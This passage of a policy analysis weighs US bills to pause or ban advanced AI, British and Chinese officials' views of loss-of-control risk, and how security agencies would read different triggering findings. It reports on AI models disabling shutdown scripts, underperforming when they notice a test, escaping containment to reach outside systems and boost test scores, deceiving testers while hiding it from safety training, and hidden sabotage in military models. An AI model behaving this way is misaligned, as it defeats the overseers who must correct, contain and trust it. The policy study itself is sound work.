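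Its definition of loss of control is very broad. It would cover any AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators, even if someone could switch it off a minute later. All four of the summer's incidents would count, but a chatbot that ignores an instruction might count too. Officials who used this definition would need another way to distinguish emergencies from minor problems.

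The bill's most drastic provisions concern what might follow the tests. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including any licensing requirements. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the programme would also develop options for managing or preventing it, including "potential nationalization". A developer might therefore welcome official confirmation of its findings but still fear nationalization.

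LegisLetter's page on the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 lists no action after the Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

In response to the 2026 incidents, lawmakers requested briefings and records from OpenAI and made further proposals. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic representative, wanted to add language on containing AI systems to a bill called the FRONTIER Act and have a committee take it up in September (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). A bipartisan "kill switch" bill in the House would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. This would make a halt easier to carry out, but the bill doesn't settle who should order one or when.

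### From licences to a ban

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, first tried to slow AI with the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would stop construction of new AI data centres until federal safeguards are in place. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) defines these as facilities that develop or run AI models at scale, or that draw more than 20 megawatts and use high-performance server racks or liquid cooling. The summary cites calls for a moratorium on AI development and a prohibition on superintelligence, so the bill addresses more than local complaints about water and electricity.

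Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version in June 2026 with nine co-sponsors, all Democrats, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It went to the committees on Energy and Commerce and on Foreign Affairs, and PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* still lists it there. A ban on construction doesn't stop anyone from training a model in an existing data centre, but its effect would grow over the following years as companies went without the capacity they had planned.

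On 23 September 2026 Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, proposed a bill that targets AI models themselves. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, all development of advanced AI would pause until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, adds that developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence already built. Companies that broke the law would face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which they compare to the penalties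 for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

In the sponsors' summary, superintelligence includes AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains. That is close to the U.S.-China Commission's definition of AGI, so Sanders and Casar would ban much the same thing that the commission wanted the country to race towards. Companies could also argue for years about whether a model already on sale meets the definition. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition is narrower because it also requires that the AI can work autonomously for long stretches and might modify itself in ways that escape human control.

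An alternative test in the Sanders bill is closer to a conventional security concern. It covers any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. A security official who found the first definition too broad could still accept this one.

Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders's argument that "It doesn't take a genius" to say slow down would also not persuade members worried mainly about China.

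### Slotkin's plan

With those members' concern in mind, Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced AI models, building new data centres and selling powerful chips to China. She made the proposal in an interview for Popli's *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (2026), published on 7 December, and argued that reining in AI was a pressing matter of national security. Before entering politics, she served three tours in Iraq as a CIA analyst and was later a senior Pentagon official responsible for international security.

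Slotkin also wants a joint congressional committee on AI safety with members from both parties. Her model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress set up in 1946 to oversee civilian and military uses of nuclear technology. *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects* (McNamara, 2026) reports that her plan also includes an oversight agency and an AI Bill of Rights. She wrote in *Now is the moment for action* (Slotkin, 2026) that the country needed guardrails now, "Not in a year or two."

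This went much further than the AI Guardrails Act she had introduced in March, which would restrict only how the Defense Department uses AI. According to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use Around Lethal Force* (2026), the act would bar the department from letting autonomous weapons kill without human authorisation, spying on Americans with AI, or using AI to launch nuclear weapons.

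The joint committee may be the most practical part of the plan. Responsibility for AI is now split among committees on defence, commerce, energy and other subjects. A single committee with security clearances would give a developer one place in Congress to report a classified triggering finding. Slotkin (2026) wants it to have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight". Only the two chambers can pass laws, but the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could send bills to both, which joint committees can rarely do. The 1946 law also required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep that committee fully informed.

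The atomic committee is a poor precedent for restraint, however. Its leaders pressed President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, and the American arsenal grew from a handful of weapons to more than 30,000 during the committee's first two decades. The 1946 law that created the committee also cut off nuclear cooperation even with Britain, a wartime partner. Expert oversight by Congress kept the technology under tight control but didn't slow its development. A joint committee on AI could also fail to slow development if its members came to see their job as protecting the American lead.

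The government would also impose Slotkin's pause on the whole industry, rather than leaving the decision to one company. A senator who wants every American developer to stop would be unlikely to punish the first one that did, so her position counts against the cruder forms of the backlash argument. But she is in the opposition, and she made the proposal a month after an election in which AI had been a campaign issue. Someone trained in intelligence and defence can evidently make a security case for stopping, but we can't infer from this that the CIA or the Pentagon agrees with her.

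### Would a chip ban make a pause affordable?

Slotkin combines restraint in the United States with efforts to deny China the means to advance, so that China would slow down too. The underlying idea, which Beall had described at the 2025 hearing, is that a race depends on relative speed, so a country can keep its lead by slowing its rival as well as by speeding up.

Suppose the American lead is seven months, within the range David Sacks gave, and all American developers stop for six months. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, the lead shrinks to one month. If a chip ban halves their speed, they gain only three months, and the United States ends the pause with a reasonable lead of four months.

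The chip ban doesn't require a pause. With the ban alone, American developers would advance six months while Chinese developers advanced three, and the American lead would grow to ten months. Adding a pause would shorten that lead by six months, just as it would without a ban. The ban therefore makes the loss tolerable, but the pause still has to reduce the danger enough to justify losing six months. Dario Amodei similarly wrote that the United States should slow China enough to "afford the pacing in democracies", as Newsweek reported in *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

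A chip ban would also take time to work. Chinese developers would keep the chips they already have, and smugglers would supply more. Beall cited an estimate that smugglers brought about 100,000 advanced chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in 2024. Mahnken, who supports export controls, warned that the controls wouldn't be enough because China would get better at making its own chips. If the ban took a year to slow Chinese developers, it would do little to help a six-month pause that began on the same day.

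Mahnken warned against slowing down in his testimony, but he also called China a "fast follower" whose system feeds on other countries' innovations. If he is right, halting frontier AI development in the United States would itself slow China, because it would have less to follow.

Sanders combined the two policies before Slotkin did. His data centre bill would restrict exports of AI computing hardware, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders, AOC Push for Pausing Data Centres to Regulate AI Progress*. His superintelligence bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements and export controls against superintelligence everywhere. Slotkin adds the credibility of someone who has worked on security, and she presents the whole plan as a matter of national security.

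### The security case against slowing down

Mahnken gave the fullest version of the opposing argument in 2025. He thought the United States could lose either by letting China steal its innovations or by taking "counsel of our fears" and slowing until China overtook it. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican, reasoned the same way in September 2026. He said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China", and that would threaten every American. Johnson was objecting to almost any hasty regulation, so he would presumably object even more strongly to a pause.

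Some Democrats agree. In *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, Liccardo (2026), a California Democrat, responded to Sanders's call for a data centre moratorium by arguing that no amount of regulation would stop AI development and that slowing innovation would only ensure "that China writes the rules for the next century". Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) quotes Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, on the "overwhelming consensus" that America must lead the AI race. He cited that consensus when attacking the administration for selling chips to China. Meeks would thus support one half of Slotkin's approach, but his reason for doing so counts against the other half.

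At the 2025 hearing, members and witnesses discussed the risk that companies would build data centres abroad if they couldn't get enough power at home. Beall thought this was acceptable for a while if American companies controlled the chips, but he didn't want other countries to become AI superpowers. A ban on building data centres at home could also push companies abroad, and it would leave American cyber defenders with less computing power to run existing models.

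All of these arguments bear on a long national pause far more than on a few weeks' halt at one company.

### How far "bipartisan" goes

Some AI measures have bipartisan support, but the ones that would stop development do not, even though supporters of AI legislation often describe concern about AI as bipartisan.

| Measure | Sponsors from both parties? | How far it goes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
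| AI Futures Steering Committee | Yes; part of a defence law with votes from both parties | Study | Law since December 2025 |
| Romney, Reed, Moran and King framework (2024) | Yes; two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent | Oversight of frontier hardware, development and deployment | Proposal only |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Yes; Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Compulsory tests; no release for developers that refuse | In committee |
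| House "kill switch" bill | Yes | Ability to shut systems down | Not passed |
| Senate bill on catastrophic risks | Yes | Testing and reporting | No published text by mid-September 2026 |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | No; Sanders (I) and Democrats | Pause on construction | In committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No; Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Licence, pause and ban | Introduced September 2026 |
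| Slotkin's plan | No; one Democrat | Pause on models and construction | Announced December 2026 |

None of the measures in the table with Republican sponsors would impose a pause. The 2024 framework came closest to controlling development, because it would have required developers of the most advanced models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks. But its four sponsors also wanted any new rules to protect "America's competitive edge", according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* (Office of Sen. Reed).

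Republicans and Democrats agree more readily on denying technology to China. At the 2025 hearing, the committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat announced a joint bill to keep Chinese and Russian AI models out of the federal government. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has a bill on oversight of chip exports and says that keeping American chips from China would let the United States move further ahead (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026). By November 2026, anger at the chipmaker Nvidia had led many Republicans to signal support for tighter export controls, according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*.

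The chip ban in Slotkin's plan could pass without the pause. American developers would then remain free to speed up, which Mast wants and Slotkin is trying to avoid.

### Stalemate, then new majorities

Congress returned from its summer recess on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown. The House had four working days left before members went home to campaign. CBS News reported that Congress was stalling on AI (*As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), an AFP report published by eNCA, described divisions within the parties as well as between them. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI, which Johnson opposed. Sanders wanted a pause and a ban, while other Democrats preferred tougher safety reviews or compulsory reporting. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader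 in the Senate, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on frontier testing, China's access to chips and AI-enabled cyberattacks.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and 16 colleagues urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi Jinping on developing, testing and using frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. An agreement would address the objection about China more directly than a chip ban, but it would take longer and need Beijing's consent.

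Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January, with Cantwell in line to lead the committee where the Hawley-Blumenthal bill has stalled. Mackenzie Arnold and Spencer Amdur argue in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (2026) that Congress, not the states, should now control a technology central to national security.

A pause is still unlikely to become law soon. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who rejects a slowdown, could veto a bill that passed. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats would need many Republican votes to reach either number, and the Republicans who work with them on AI safety have chosen milder measures.

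Two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, are founding the newest bipartisan group, the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Whitesides told Newsweek that doing nothing and banning AI were not the only options, and that he wanted targeted measures that let innovation continue. Thomas Massie, a Republican who is leaving the House, doubts that Congress will pass even those, because technology companies help write the rules and finance the campaigns of the members who vote on them.

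## How British and Chinese authorities read the risk

Congressional opponents of a pause mostly assume that Chinese developers would keep going. If Chinese officials feared the same hazard and held their own developers back, the United States would lose less of its lead. Under the gain-and-loss rule, it loses 1.5 months of lead in a three-month pause if rivals exploit half of the pause (k = 0.5). If Chinese developers also stopped for half of that time, k would fall to about 0.25 and the loss to 0.75 months. The pause would also remove more of the danger, because fewer people would be recreating the hazard elsewhere.

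British officials can't lower k in this way, because Britain isn't racing the United States. Britain also has little national lead to protect, since Google DeepMind, though based in London, belongs to an American company. The views of British agencies therefore give some idea of how security officials judge the danger when their own country would lose little from a delay.

### MI5's warning

On 16 October 2025, in his annual speech on threats to Britain, MI5 director general Ken McCallum said the domestic security service had to start thinking about a possible future danger from "autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control", The Independent reported. He added that it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential to cause harm.

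McCallum treated misuse separately, as something already happening. Terrorists were using AI for propaganda and to scout targets, and hostile states were using it to manipulate elections and improve their cyberattacks, according to Insurance Journal (2025). He also described near-record numbers of terrorism investigations and fast-rising threats from other states (Hull & Humber Chamber, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, 2025). A security chief with that workload has little reason to bring up loss of control unless he takes it seriously. He spoke nine months before the Hugging Face breach, so he wasn't reacting to it.

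He said he was not "forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", LBC reported, and he didn't ask any developer to stop. But he treated loss of control as part of his service's job. The Harris brothers had spent a long time looking for an American bureau that would do the same.

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not an intelligence agency. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025 to emphasise serious risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The institute tests models but is not a regulator, so it can't order a company to delay one. If an American developer paused over an alarming result, the institute could tell ministers whether the result was sound, provided the company shared the model. The White House's reported request in September to withhold models from British testers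 suggests that Washington would also have a say in whether the company shared it.

British agencies have so far responded to worrying results with advice on defence, as the National Cyber Security Centre did after the institute's December 2026 test.

British politicians have gone further than the agencies. By December 2025 more than 100 members of the two houses of Parliament had backed a campaign by ControlAI, a group that wants to prevent superintelligence, for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. One of them, the former defence secretary Des Browne, compared the danger of superintelligence to that of nuclear war. He left the Ministry of Defence in 2008, so his support doesn't show its current view. A government could also introduce the rules the campaign wanted without halting any AI work.

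### Loss of control in Chinese doctrine

Chinese officials were writing about loss of control well before American executives called for a slowdown. TC260, the national committee that sets cybersecurity standards, published its AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024. In version 2.0, a year later, it made preventing loss of control one of the guiding principles and warned that AI could spread the knowledge needed for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 to build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The national emergency plan, which the government revised that February, also covers AI security incidents.

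TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, is more specific. The committee writes that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that people need to watch whether the speed and direction of that improvement will exceed their ability to predict and control it. It describes models that disabled their shutdown scripts, models that deliberately did worse once they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. The last example fits the Hugging Face breach, though the committee names no company.

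On misuse, the committee worries most that attackers can now launch a complex cyberattack by describing it in ordinary language. It separately lists attacks that AI agents start by themselves, in which an agent with a legitimate task breaks the rules to complete it and attacks a system that nobody told it to attack.

An American security official could agree with nearly all of this, but TC260 doesn't conclude that anyone should stop developing AI. It says the first priority is to promote innovation and development, and it wants supervised "sandboxes" where developers can make mistakes safely. It also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they cut off supplies of chips and software. If Elissa Slotkin's plan became American policy, the pause would come with a chip ban, which is one of the risks TC260 lists.

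In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that the framework is guidance rather than law, although regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies.

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, is a closer counterpart to an American security chief than a standards committee is. In an essay published the same weekend as Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, he listed six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of China's political regime, according to Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports his concern that hostile use of AI could expose weaknesses in critical systems. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he wanted a comprehensive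 risk control system set up quickly.

Much of this fear is about misuse. The translator David Cowhig (2026) gives the example of AI cheaply producing persuasive, human-sounding opinion at industrial scale, which could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. That threat is a reason to control what AI tells people in China, but a halt at an American laboratory would do little to reduce it.

### China's answer to the slowdown call

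On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's call, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026).

A day later, he gave a milder answer when a journalist asked him directly about the slowdown and the risks of AI. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) quotes him as saying that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards "to prevent it from getting out of control". He cited the new framework as evidence that China was doing so. He also said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main forum. As reported, he neither accepted a slowdown nor refused one outright.

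Experts quoted in Chinese state media were blunter. In the Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), they argued that Americans who wanted to slow down and those who didn't shared the aim of containing China. This claim had some basis, because Amodei also wanted to slow China down.

Other Chinese experts accepted part of his argument. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), also published by the Global Times, they argued that winning the race would not protect the winner from AI's risks, which is the assumption that turns the race into a trust dilemma. They concluded that the two countries should cooperate and that Washington should stop treating AI as a contest.

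Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research company Omdia, said in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. His comment leaves open whether Beijing would accept a pause it had helped design.

Xi visited Washington later that month and said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xie Feng, China's ambassador, then told Newsweek that the two countries should fit "guardrails and brakes" together instead of running an arms race, as quoted in *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). This was the closest any of these officials came to supporting a slowdown, though Xie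 didn't say when either country should use the brakes.

American officials describe the agreement modestly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China would keep competing while sharing testing methods and warning each other about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the warning channel. By mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain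 Unclear* (2026)).

If the finding that led a developer to pause were serious enough, American officials could still use the channel to share it with Beijing, and Chinese officials might then raise their own estimate of the danger. But American officials would hesitate to tell a rival that a leading American laboratory had paused, and Chinese officials might dismiss the warning as more fear-mongering.

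### What China has done

Since 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and register most public chatbots with the internet regulator before launching them. Regulators could use these requirements, or informal pressure, to hold back a model they thought might escape human control.

The Kimi K3 incident in August 2026 gave the authorities an occasion to address the risk. About five weeks later, China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a framework that describes advanced models escaping test restrictions and connecting to outside networks, without naming any. Moonshot released its next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. TC260 had already warned that anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model, and that the developer can't repair every copy.

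Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, first removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, so it was willing to give up some capability to limit misuse. But this didn't address the model's tendency to leave a test environment.

The Chinese government is meanwhile spreading AI as widely as it can. Its "AI Plus" programme covers science, industry and daily life, and more than 500 million people there had used AI applications by mid-2026, according to Cowhig. The armed forces are buying AI too. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected more than 2,800 notices of AI-related military contracts from 2023 and 2024, though these purchases came before the latest warnings.

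On 2 December Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong, "Development is paramount." Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports that Gao wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding it back. Gao is an adviser and doesn't speak for the Ministry of State Security, but his position is consistent with the priority TC260 gives to development.

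The warnings may still be sincere. American officials also fear models that they want to use, as their short-lived restrictions in June showed.

### Real concern or diplomacy?

An American official might suspect that Beijing talks about danger to slow the United States. China is behind, so it would benefit from a joint pause that mainly held back the leader. Xie's remark fits this interpretation best, because he made it to an American magazine while complaining about an "iron curtain" around AI.

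The Chinese foreign ministry's first response does not fit well with the idea that China's statements are meant to slow American developers. When the heads of the leading American developers were asking to slow down in September, Guo called it fear-mongering. A government that wanted them to slow down could have welcomed the request. If the Chinese statements are diplomacy, their aim is more likely to be access to chips and a say in the global rules.

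There is better evidence that at least some of the concern is real. Officials have expressed it in Chinese, in documents meant for Chinese companies and agencies, since before the slowdown debate began. The Ministry of State Security also has a selfish reason to worry, because it exists to protect the Party. Further evidence could help to separate the two interpretations:

| Evidence | If officials fear losing control | If they mainly want concessions | Known so far |
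|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings inside China | As strong as those abroad | Milder than those abroad | Strong in both |
| Use of the incident channel | They report accidents with Chinese models | They ask only about American models | No public rules on what to report |
| Model releases | They delay a risky Chinese model | They let Chinese developers carry on | Moonshot released a successor to Kimi K3 within three months |
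| Verification | They let outsiders check limits in China | They want limits but refuse checks | Agreement to exchange testing methods |

The last three rows deserve more weight than the first because a government that delays its own developer's model gives up something its rivals can use, while one that issues a warning gives up almost nothing.

Even sincere fear among Chinese officials would not be enough to reduce what the United States would lose by pausing. TC260 worries that uneven progress in AI will upset the balance of security in cyberspace, so a frightened Chinese official could decide to catch up faster. For k to fall, Chinese developers would have to slow down, and no official quoted here has offered that. The first real test may come through the incident channel, when Chinese officials have to decide whether to tell Washington about the next case like Kimi K3.

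## Which findings would be read as threats

American officials can't count on China to slow down, so their reaction to a pause will depend heavily on the finding that prompted it. *Superintelligence Strategy* divides AI's threats to national security into threats from rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI systems. A pause can reduce the danger from the last two, but it may also help a rival state.

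In March 2025, about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, tried to match government responses to AI dangers at an Ottawa workshop co-hosted by Canada's Privy Council Office. *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's summary of the workshop, makes very different recommendations for different futures. If AI progress stalled, governments should promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences. If AI gave attackers significant help, they should limit its development or its spread. It also recommends that governments prevent anyone from building AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. The summary does not necessarily reflect every participant's view, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota think the recommendations will work only if other countries join in.

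### Four tests

Four questions help predict how an agency will read a triggering finding. The list is an inference from what officials have done and written, and no agency uses it.

1. Could hostile actors gain more from it than the state does? A government already employs virologists and hackers, so a model that helps beginners mostly helps other people.
2. Can the state use the capability safely itself? If so, a halt takes something away from it. If the model might escape or work against its users, the state has less to lose.
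3. Would one developer's halt reduce the country's exposure? It would do little if attackers could switch to a competitor's model.
4. Can an agency check the claim? If not, officials have only the company's word.

Officials are most likely to read a finding as a threat when the answers to the four questions are yes, no, yes and yes. In the gain-and-loss rule, the first two answers affect the size of the harm and the value of the lead, and the third affects how much a pause lowers the probability of harm. The fourth affects whether officials believe any of those estimates. The third question is easy to overlook, because an agency can be very worried about a finding and still see no use in a pause.

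### Seven findings

The answers below are judgements, and several would change with the details of the case.

| Finding | Do hostile actors gain more? | Can the state use it safely? | Does one halt reduce exposure? | Can an agency check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological uplift for beginners | Yes | For defence only | Yes, if few other models offer it | Yes, but laboratory trials are slow |
| Autonomous cyberattack ability | Depends on how fast defenders patch | Largely | For some months | Yes |
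| Breach of containment | Not the main issue | Not until the developer fixes it | Yes | Yes, from logs and victims |
| Hidden sabotage or disloyalty in a military model | Yes, if one of them planted it | No | Only if the armed forces also stop using the model | With difficulty |
| Theft of model weights | Yes | Yes | Only for models not yet stolen | Often |
| AI automating AI research | Unclear | Disputed | Little, if rivals continue | In part |
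| General misalignment score or ethical concern | No | Usually | Little | Poorly |

The next table shows the likely reaction.

| Finding | Agency most likely to act | Likely reading | Response it would prefer | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological uplift for beginners | Biodefence offices | Threat | Restricted release, or a pause before the weights become public | Moderate: inference from halts on pathogen research |
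| Autonomous cyberattack ability | NSA | Divided | Restricted release with government access | Strong: officials did this in June 2026 |
| Breach of containment | Homeland Security | Threat | A halt to the affected work, then tighter security | Fairly strong: written advice from three agencies |
| Hidden sabotage or disloyalty | Defense Department | Threat | Withdrawal of the model, perhaps takeover of the work | Weak: inference, with no public case |
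| Theft of model weights | FBI | Threat if the halt is short, lost advantage if it is long | Tighter security | Moderate on security; inference on the halt |
| AI automating AI research | White House | Lost advantage | Continued work with closer government access, perhaps takeover | Weak: inference from general statements |
| General misalignment score or ethical concern | CAISI, if anyone | Lost advantage | More testing | Moderate: inference from the Pentagon's January strategy |

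### Why an escaped agent is the clearest case

On 16 October 2026 three government bodies published their advice on what to do when an AI agent gets out of hand. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices. NIST is the standards institute that houses CAISI, and CISA is the Department of Homeland Security's cyber defence agency. (The administration now prefers to call AI "super intelligence", and CAISI has changed its name to match.)

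After an incident, the agencies want a developer to preserve the evidence, shut down the unwanted activity and notify the government. They also want it to verify and strengthen containment before the agents resume work. OpenAI had done roughly this in its September pause, which ended two weeks earlier. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance also calls for senior executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

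This is better evidence than David Sacks's remark that companies could stop if they liked, because serving security agencies recommend that companies stop something. If the incident happened while a company was training its best model, following the advice could amount to a safety pause. But the agencies advise halting the affected activity, not slowing frontier AI in general, and they don't promise that a company that follows the advice will keep its contracts.

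Their definition of an incident is also more useful than the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Theirs requires an agent to take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's limits on its task or human oversight of it. The Hugging Face breach clearly qualifies, while a chatbot ignoring a formatting request doesn't. Anthropic's three incidents are harder to classify, because Anthropic had told the models to attack.

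Containment failures pass the third test because the country is somewhat safer if even one developer stops, whether or not the others do. To use invented numbers, suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance per month of a serious escape. The monthly chance of at least one escape is about 9.6%, and it falls to about 7.8% if one developer stops. This reasoning doesn't apply to misuse. If five models can each help an attacker, withdrawing one achieves almost nothing, because the attacker can use another. The containment benefit of one developer stopping would shrink if competitors rushed to fill the gap. Still, an official can see some value in this kind of halt without believing that China or even the rest of the American industry will slow down.

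CISA responded quite differently to misuse six weeks later. On 30 November it issued an alert about toolkits that let attackers run hacking agents (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). CISA said the toolkits increased the speed and scale of attacks but didn't change the attackers' methods or the weaknesses they targeted. The next day the FBI's director promoted a six-step programme to make organisations more resilient. This is sensible advice when the tools are already in circulation and no single developer can recall them by stopping work.

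### Dangers that a pause may not fix

Evidence that a model secretly works against its users would alarm the Pentagon more than almost any other finding. Such a model might write code with a hidden flaw, or give worse advice in a particular kind of conflict. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reviews research that suggests such behaviour would be hard to rule out. Its examples include models that researchers had deliberately trained to deceive. The deception survived safety training, which sometimes taught the models to recognise a test and hide their behaviour better. A model that passed its tests could therefore still be working against its users.

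A training halt wouldn't make the copies already in military use any safer. The Pentagon would want to remove the model and find out who was responsible, and if it was a foreign saboteur, the matter would become a counter-intelligence case. The developer could lose its contract over the flaw whether or not it paused. The public might never hear about the flaw. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026) points out that governments want to conceal how they use AI in security work, and that suppliers have commercial and contractual reasons not to disclose failures in that work.

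A halt can't recover stolen weights. If a foreign service has copied a company's best model, a long halt gives that service time to catch up with the company's next one. A short halt makes more sense if the intruder may still be inside the network, because any new model the company trains could be stolen too. The FBI would probably care most about removing the intruder, and would have little reason to ask how well the model had behaved.

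It is harder to predict whether officials would see a threat in evidence that AI is automating AI research. Some fear that this would make progress too fast for people to control. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A*, Steven Kelly, a former FBI agent and White House official, says that loss of control could undermine human agency "regardless of which nation develops it". Officials who agree with him could regard automated research as a threat even if the United States were doing it. But the White House has an obvious reason to want faster research, and it's unclear what measurement would show that research had become too fast.

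In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the US can run frontier research below full speed without losing its lead. On his account, America's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, a multiyear lead that would survive a research slowdown. Companies would keep deploying their existing models during the slowdown. His argument reduces the strategic objection to slowing down, but he takes the safety case for doing so as given. The argument also applies only to the country as a whole, since a single company that stopped automating its research would lose ground to American competitors while hardly changing the national risk.

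Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that laboratories should be accountable for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China, according to a Reuters report that Qi relays. Such a company would probably encounter this view in Washington. His remarks support a lost-advantage reading, though he wasn't discussing automated research in particular.

Officials would have the least reason to read a general misalignment score as a threat. If a company reports that its model deceived testers in 5% of cases, up from 2%, an official can't tell whether the country is in more danger. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or on the best warning signs. An ethical objection, such as concern for the model's welfare, may be sincere and important but still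 fall outside a security agency's responsibilities.

### Warning signs agreed in advance

Intelligence agencies have a method for deciding when scattered signs justify action. During the Cold War, American analysts listed the steps an enemy would take before an attack, such as moving troops or preparing missiles, and then watched for them. An item on the list is an "indicator", and evidence that it is happening is an "indication". Because analysts write the list beforehand, officials can also agree on how to respond to each sign before it appears.

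IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* applies this method to AI. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goals that match the intended ones only in training, and gradual drift away from safe behaviour. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose six warning levels:

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications |
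| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
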